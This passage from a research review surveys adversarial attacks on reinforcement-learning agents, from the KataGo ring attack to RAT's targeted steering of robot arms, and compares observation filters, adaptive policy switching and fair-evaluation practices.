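For nine rounds, the second defence alternated between training an attacker and training the program. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that attacker and kept its defences against the earlier ones, but new attackers still beat it.

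The third defence was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The ring attack worked on this program too, so the type of network was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against opponents like itself may never encounter the positions the attack creates.

The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. "Search" is the number of steps the program spends exploring possible continuations before each move. With 64 steps, KataGo already plays at a superhuman level.

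| Defence | Search | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing power, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | less than 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | not stated |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps before each move. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more search also lowered the win rate of a new ring attacker against KataGo's December 2023 version, from 65% at 4,096 steps to 27% at 65,536.

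Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. They therefore think a program might become fully robust by training on enough different attacks, but finding these attacks is the bottleneck. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. No Go program seems to have passed such a test since.

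*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in poker and other games when an attacker removes some of the agent's options. Longer training did not help the agents recover, and attacks prepared for one agent also worked on others. In one family of poker games, a targeted attacker did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Tests with random disturbances may therefore become more misleading as tasks get larger.

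These games are the closest model for attackers who share an environment with the agent, such as other drivers. They are weaker evidence about small sensor errors. A Go attacker can steer the game into positions the program has never seen, but an attacker limited to ε = 0.1 must keep every reading close to its true value. Smoothing can limit the effect of all readings in that range, including those no known attacker has used. But the ATLA agent's collapse under PA-AD shows that agents also overfit to attackers who use sensor errors.

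### An attacker with a different goal

Most of these scores measure lost reward, but an attacker may want something more specific. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RAT*, give the example of a robot that collects coins. An ordinary attacker keeps it away from the coins, whereas a more dangerous one steers it into a bomb. Their attack, RAT, trains several parts at the same time:

1. A teacher compares pairs of short recordings and picks the one closer to the behaviour the attacker wants. In the experiments, a program did this job.
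2. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
3. An "intention policy" learns to earn the predicted reward, which makes it an example of the desired behaviour.
4. The attacker learns to falsify the victim's readings so that the victim acts like the intention policy.

A further network gives more weight to the states that matter most for the attack. In step 2, if the model gives two recordings total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first is

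exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%.

Bai and colleagues tried to make simulated robot arms do the opposite of their task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. Their attack, RAT, succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts on four tasks. Given the same kind of learned reward, PA-AD succeeded in 10% to 79% and the original learned attacker in 2% to 63%. An agent that withstands attacks on its reward may therefore still be easy to steer.

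The researchers also used RAT for training. RAT-ATLA replaces ATLA's usual attacker with RAT. RAT-WocaR needs no additional runs to train an attacker. It estimates how much reward the intention policy would earn and trains the agent to keep this low. The table shows the average reward under the RAT attack, with standard deviations:

| Task | ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 469 ± 11 | 874 ± 444 | 774 ± 241 |
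| Unlock a door | 393 ± 36 | 477 ± 203 | 525 ± 78 |
| Open a tap | 610 ± 293 | 442 ± 167 | 1,223 ± 102 |
| Close a tap | 1,362 ± 149 | 1,048 ± 343 | 1,369 ± 158 |

Training on RAT helped the ATLA agent with doors but made it worse with taps, even under the attack it had practised against. RAT-WocaR did at least as well as ATLA on every task, but Bai and colleagues did not test an ordinary WocaR agent, so we don't know whether RAT made the difference. The table also reports reward rather than how often the attacker got the behaviour it wanted, which matters more here.

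### Filters that do more harm than the attack

Engineers can also leave the policy as it is and filter its observations. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) benchmarked such filters in *RoAd-RL*, published in June. They trained six agents, using the algorithms DQN, PPO and SAC on both a lunar lander and a simulated motorway. They tested each agent under three attacks and no attack, with each of seven filters and no filter, for a total of 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations. They ran each one 600 times with attack budgets from 0 to 0.05.

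The score is the average return over this range of budgets, divided by the agent's return without an attack or a filter. If the return falls in a straight line from 200 to 100 as the budget grows, the score is 150 / 200 = 0.75. A negative score means the agent lost points overall.

The table shows four of the results. FGSM changes the readings in one gradient step, while PGD takes ten smaller steps. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations, and feature squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels. Outlier clipping limits unusual readings, and the detector replaces any observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it did not flag.

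| Agent and attack | No filter | Temporal smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Motorway, DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

On the lander, the detector and outlier clipping did far more damage than the attacks. They probably flag fast but genuine movements as suspicious, so the policy acts on wrong or outdated readings. Temporal smoothing was the best filter there. It improved five of the six results for the DQN and SAC agents and recovered about 40% of what the SAC agent had lost under PGD.

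Mohan and colleagues conclude that temporal smoothing is consistently strong, but it cut the SAC agent's score on the motorway by almost half. The attacks had not harmed this agent, so the smoothing alone caused the drop. Smoothing averages recent readings, which delays what the policy sees. If a reading rises from 10 to 11 to 12, the policy receives 11 when the true value is already 12.

The benchmark has several other limits:

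- The attacks target the policy and ignore the filter. An adaptive attacker could beat temporal smoothing by shifting three readings in a row in the same direction.
- The PPO agent on the lander was so poor that some attacks improved its score.
- The PPO agent on the motorway scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and filter in the published table. It may hardly use its observations at all.
- For agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, ε limits the straight-line distance, so an attacker who shifts all 25 motorway readings equally can move each by only ε/5. This may be why the SAC agent looked so robust.

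Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work. Their results are a good reason to first test any filter without an attack, but they don't show whether filters are better or worse than policies trained to be robust.

### Switching policies after release

A fixed policy must prepare for every attacker in advance. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead propose an agent that adapts to its attacker. Their method, Protected, uses a set of policies built one at a time. They train each new policy together with an attacker and look for the pair in which the new policy beats all the earlier ones by the widest margin against that attacker, so each addition covers an attack that the set handled badly.

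After release, the software picks a policy at random for each run and then updates the probabilities:

probability of a policy ∝ exp(η × its estimated total reward)

The estimate corrects for the software trying some policies more often than others, and η sets how quickly the software adapts. If two policies have estimated totals of 3 and 1 and η is 1, the software picks the better one 88% of the time.

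With five policies, Protected scored higher than WocaR-RL under PA-AD on all four robots, for example 4,312 points compared with 3,164 on Ant. It scored almost as well with three policies. The attackers had trained against the whole set of policies and accounted for the agent switching to its best one, so this was an adaptive test. The largest lead was on Walker2d, with 5,803 points compared with 2,722, but another table in the paper lists Protected at 4,239 for what appears to be the same test.

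Switching alone was not enough. When Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to a set of three policies (ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR), the set scored 3,246 on Ant.

The theory shows how slow adaptation can be. With K policies and T runs, the average loss compared with always using the best policy in the set is at most

2 × √(K × ln K / T)

as a share of the highest possible return. With five policies and 800 runs, this is 20%. Guaranteeing 5% would take about 12,900 runs. Liu and colleagues also proved that some tasks need an enormous number of policies. In their example, a task with ten steps needs at least 1,024 to come close to the best response to every attacker.

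For Half Cheetah, the software may need 800 runs to find the best policy, which could mean up to 11 hours under attack after release. That might be acceptable for a warehouse robot that drops parcels, even if it is not for a self-driving car. The agent also still needs policies that work, and Protected finds them by training against live attackers, so adaptation adds to robust training without removing the need to attack the agent.

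### How many attacks a test needs

The final test of an agent trained without attacks may take far fewer attacked rollouts than adversarial training would, depending on where the attackers learn.

In their own tests, Liu and colleagues trained 108 attackers against each method and reported the results of the strongest one. Each attacker trained for 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant. On Hopper, that comes to 540 million steps, 54 times as many as ATLA needs to train both its agent and its attacker. A real Hopper would spend 50 days under attack. Searching for the worst case on a real machine would therefore do much more damage than the training the engineer wanted to avoid.

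The engineer can do most of this search in a simulator and use the real machine only to check the result, much as Shi and colleagues did with ANYmal. Testing five of the strongest attackers for 50 runs each on a real Hopper would cause at most 250 falls and take at most 33 minutes of running, compared with an estimated 6,000 to 27,000 falls for training with ATLA. A harness and a technician can make 250 expected falls fairly harmless. For an insulin pump, the search could use a computer model of the patient, leaving at most a few short, supervised tests on people.

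*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations in which an agent fails. MADRID still has to run the agent in those situations, but it uses less compute than methods that train an attacker, because an attacker needs millions of steps to learn.

If a real robot survives all 50 runs against one attacker, its true failure rate against that attacker could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. A longer test without failures would lower that limit. An attacker trained in a simulator has also not adapted to the real robot, so the robot's survival rate may be higher than it would be against an attacker that had. The engineer could let the attacker keep learning on the robot for a short time, but the robot would fall more often.

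But none of this is a reason to train against a live attacker. An agent trained under attack needs the same test, because it may have learned to resist only the attacker it trained against. On a real machine, the falls during live training therefore add to those during the test.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The published comparisons often give one method an advantage that has nothing to do with how it handles attacks. A fair one would keep these things the same:

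- **The agent:** the learning algorithm, the network and whether it has memory.
- **The attack:** where it enters, how large it may be and how the budget measures size.
- **The training steps:** the total, including those the attackers need. Vinitsky and colleagues kept it constant, but comparisons of ATLA and WocaR-RL usually don't.
- **The test:** the number of new attackers, how long each one trains and how much tuning it gets. All of them should train against the complete agent, including its filters.
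- **The choice of agent:** researchers should compare typical agents with typical ones. Among 21 WocaR agents on Ant, the median kept 3,164 points under PA-AD and the best kept 4,273, a gap far wider than WocaR-RL's lead over PA-ATLA.

Testing an agent against more attackers also tends to lower its worst measured score by chance. If an agent's reward has a standard deviation of 500 between runs, an average over 50 runs is typically off by about 70 points. The lowest of 100 such averages will be about 180 points too low even if all the attackers are equally strong. Researchers can correct this by running the most damaging attacker again and reporting only the new result.

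They should also report how many attacked steps and falls each method needed, separately for training and testing. An engineer with a real robot may prefer an agent that scores slightly lower under attack if its training did not involve thousands of deliberate falls.
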